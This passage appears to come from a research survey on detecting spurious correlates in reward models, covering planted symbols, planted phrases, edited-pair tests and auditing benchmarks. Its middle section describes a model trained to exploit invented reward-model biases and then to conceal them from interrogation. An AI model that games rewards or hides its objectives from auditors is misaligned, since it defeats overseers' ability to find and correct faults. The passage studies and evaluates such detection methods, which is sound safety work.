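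The test with random fields detects overcorrection. If the ties had made the model prefer old buildings and small lobbies, its accuracy on the reversed set would have risen even though it still relied on irrelevant details. With random fields, a preference in either direction lowers accuracy.

Moya and colleagues also used edited pairs. They replaced a hotel's seven irrelevant fields with another hotel's, which leaves its value unchanged, and averaged the squared difference in reward between the two versions. After ordinary training the average was 27.4, a typical difference of about 5.2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference that large gives one of two equally good hotels a more than 99% chance of being preferred. When training included all 2,000 ties, the average was 0.48.

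The two measures sometimes disagreed. When the researchers added the ties by continuing to train the biased model instead of training a new one, accuracy with random fields rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the average squared difference also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Moya and colleagues conclude that better accuracy doesn't prove that the model depends less on the irrelevant fields. Part of the disagreement may come from scale, since doubling every score quadruples the squared difference without changing accuracy. Longer training may also have increased the effect of price and distance more than that of lobby size, so that the model chose better while still reacting strongly to lobbies. Comparing the difference with the typical gap in score between good and bad hotels would separate these explanations.

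A second task is closer to harmlessness. The researchers took pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safe reply always preferred. They inserted up to eight blue diamond symbols into each reply and gave the safe one more diamonds in about 97.5% of pairs. After ordinary training, the model was 96.1% accurate on similar pairs but 71.1% accurate when the diamonds were random. So an implicit reward can depend heavily on a meaningless symbol even when every label is correct about safety.

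Held-out comparisons from the same source would have missed the fault in both tasks, while edited pairs or labels on a rebalanced test set would have revealed it. Reading the data would have worked well for the diamonds but less well for the hotels, because a reader who didn't know the formula might reasonably assume that guests prefer newer buildings. Moya and colleagues did not test what the trained models would write, so their experiments don't show how well outcome tests would have performed.

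### A planted opening phrase

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. They then trained explicit reward models with 7 billion parameters. They describe the phrase as sycophantic, but it doesn't agree with any opinion of the user's, so the experiment tests the effect of a fixed string of words, not sycophancy.

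For the test, the researchers added the phrase to 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected replies, so it no longer indicated which reply was chosen. An ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate on HH-RLHF, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. The researchers' own method divides the network's representation of a response into a part that determines the reward and a part meant to capture irrelevant features. Its accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

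The ordinary reward's accuracy is consistent with it preferring the reply with the phrase almost every time only one reply had it. If the researchers decided independently for each reply whether to add the phrase, exactly one reply had it in 42% of test pairs. A reward that always preferred the reply with the phrase would get half of those pairs right. If it kept its usual 70.6% accuracy on the other 58%, it would score 62% overall. The actual score was slightly lower.

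Held-out pairs with the training proportions could have made the faulty reward look better than a sound one, because choosing the reply with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. The choice of test set also matters when the phrase is random. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but by only 0.2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

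Edited pairs would be ideal for testing for this fault, because adding a fixed phrase requires no rewriting. The training proportions also predict the size of the effect. Among pairs in which only one reply has the phrase, the chosen reply has it 94% of the time, so a reward that fitted the data perfectly would add ln(0.64/0.04), or 2.77 points, for the phrase. Yang and colleagues did not report this effect.

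Best-of-N would have revealed the fault only if the starting model sometimes wrote the phrase. The starting model in this experiment did, because the researchers had first trained it to. With most other models, the reward would have passed the test.

### A model trained to exploit described biases

Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind planted faults in a language model rather than in a reward. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then used DPO to teach the model to act on all but five of these biases, ranking its responses by how many biases a classifier found in each. Finally, they trained the model to hide what it was doing. No reward model with these biases existed, so the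 experiment shows how well auditors can discover what a trained model does, not whether a reward tracks its attribute.

The most direct test gave the model opportunities to exploit ten biases. The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each bias, including requests for recipes in which chocolate would be absurd. DPO made the model exploit the biases more often, including the five left out of DPO training.

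Questioning the model was much less reliable. Before the concealment training, an automated interrogator could get the model to talk about the biases. Two indirect methods also worked: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a description of a strangely behaving assistant. After that training, all three methods almost always failed. In Anthropic's original version of the experiment, the two indirect methods revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

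Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder. One of the 20 most active features responded both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the invented documents. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped auditors who didn't.

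An outcome test would therefore catch these faults only if its panel included the behaviours involved, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Because the model was trained with DPO, testers could also compare its implicit reward for the same recipe with and without chocolate, which would test a preference signal.

*Diff Mining* (2026) comes close to that by looking for the tokens whose probability fine-tuning raised most. On a model with 52 such biases and similar concealment training, it recovered individual biases. It also recovered their common theme, as "AI" was among the top tokens. But a model trained on documents about AI reward models might give that word a higher probability just because the documents used it so often. The method might find less in a model that learned its biases only from comparisons.

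### Why natural faults are harder to find

Planted correlates are usually much stronger than natural ones. When only one reply contained the phrase that Yang and colleagues planted, that reply was chosen 94% of the time. In the natural comparisons that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined, the structured reply was chosen about two thirds of the time, and the reply with jargon just over half the time. A test that easily detects the planted phrase could therefore still miss a preference for jargon.

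Natural correlates are also harder to separate from the attribute. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict its labels. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and essentially every response that contained one was the correct answer. Deleting the refusal from one of these responses may leave nothing else. Blue diamonds are easy to delete, and the seven hotel fields are easy to replace, because the researchers designed them to be separate.

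When no flaw has been planted in a reward, testers also have to guess which flaws to look for, and they can't prepare edited pairs for all of them in advance. Pang and colleagues trained a translation reward on experts' annotations of errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, and after reinforcement learning more than three quarters of the translations contained "...". In other runs, the model overused "conduct" or "in accordance with" instead. The researchers suspect that if particular words were banned, the model would just overuse more obscure ones.

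Success on planted faults is weak evidence that a test will find natural ones. Missing a planted fault is more informative, because a test that misses a strong, simple fault is unlikely to catch a subtle one.

### What a fair comparison would need

No published study appears to have run all of these tests on the same planted rewards. The nearest is *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways to audit language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding them. The investigator made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model wrote many passages for the target model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Tools that examined the network's internals helped with some models that had learned their behaviour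 from documents, but made little difference for those trained on example conversations.

The study did not include held-out labels, edited pairs of responses or optimisation against a reward. It also didn't penalise wrong guesses, which can be common. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), auditors reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, although nobody had planted one. At that rate, five independent sessions would have about a 76% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

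The way researchers plant a fault can also change which test looks best. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 small models with planted quirks using the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability, and its success at finding the quirks correlated with the models' scores on a knowledge exam (correlation 0.76). Testing the lens only on models damaged by crude training would therefore make it look worse than it is.

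A fair comparison for harmlessness rewards could work as follows:

1. Researchers start with comparisons that have separate harm labels and plant correlates of several kinds, such as a symbol, an opening apology or extra length. When only one reply has the correlate, it wins between 50% of the time, which gives a clean control, and 95%.
2. They train explicit and implicit rewards on each version and check that the rewards still work on ordinary comparisons. They then measure each correlate's true effect by inserting and removing it exactly, because a reward may ignore a planted feature.
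3. Separate teams each use one kind of test on every reward, with equal budgets. They don't know what the researchers planted, or whether a given reward has a planted fault at all. The team with edited pairs has to write its own edits.
4. Each team says whether the reward is faulty, names the correlate and estimates its effect.
5. The researchers optimise at least two starting models against every reward and check whether the reported faults appear. The theorem of Lamparth and colleagues explains why scores on a fixed test set can't replace this step.

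The results should include false alarms as well as detections. Suppose 20 of 100 rewards have a planted fault. One test detects 18 of them but also flags 20 sound rewards, so fewer than half of its alarms are real. Another detects only 12 but flags just 4 sound rewards, so three quarters of its alarms are real. The first test is more useful if a developer can easily check each alarm by editing the suspected feature, while the second is more useful if the developer would have to retrain the reward after every alarm.
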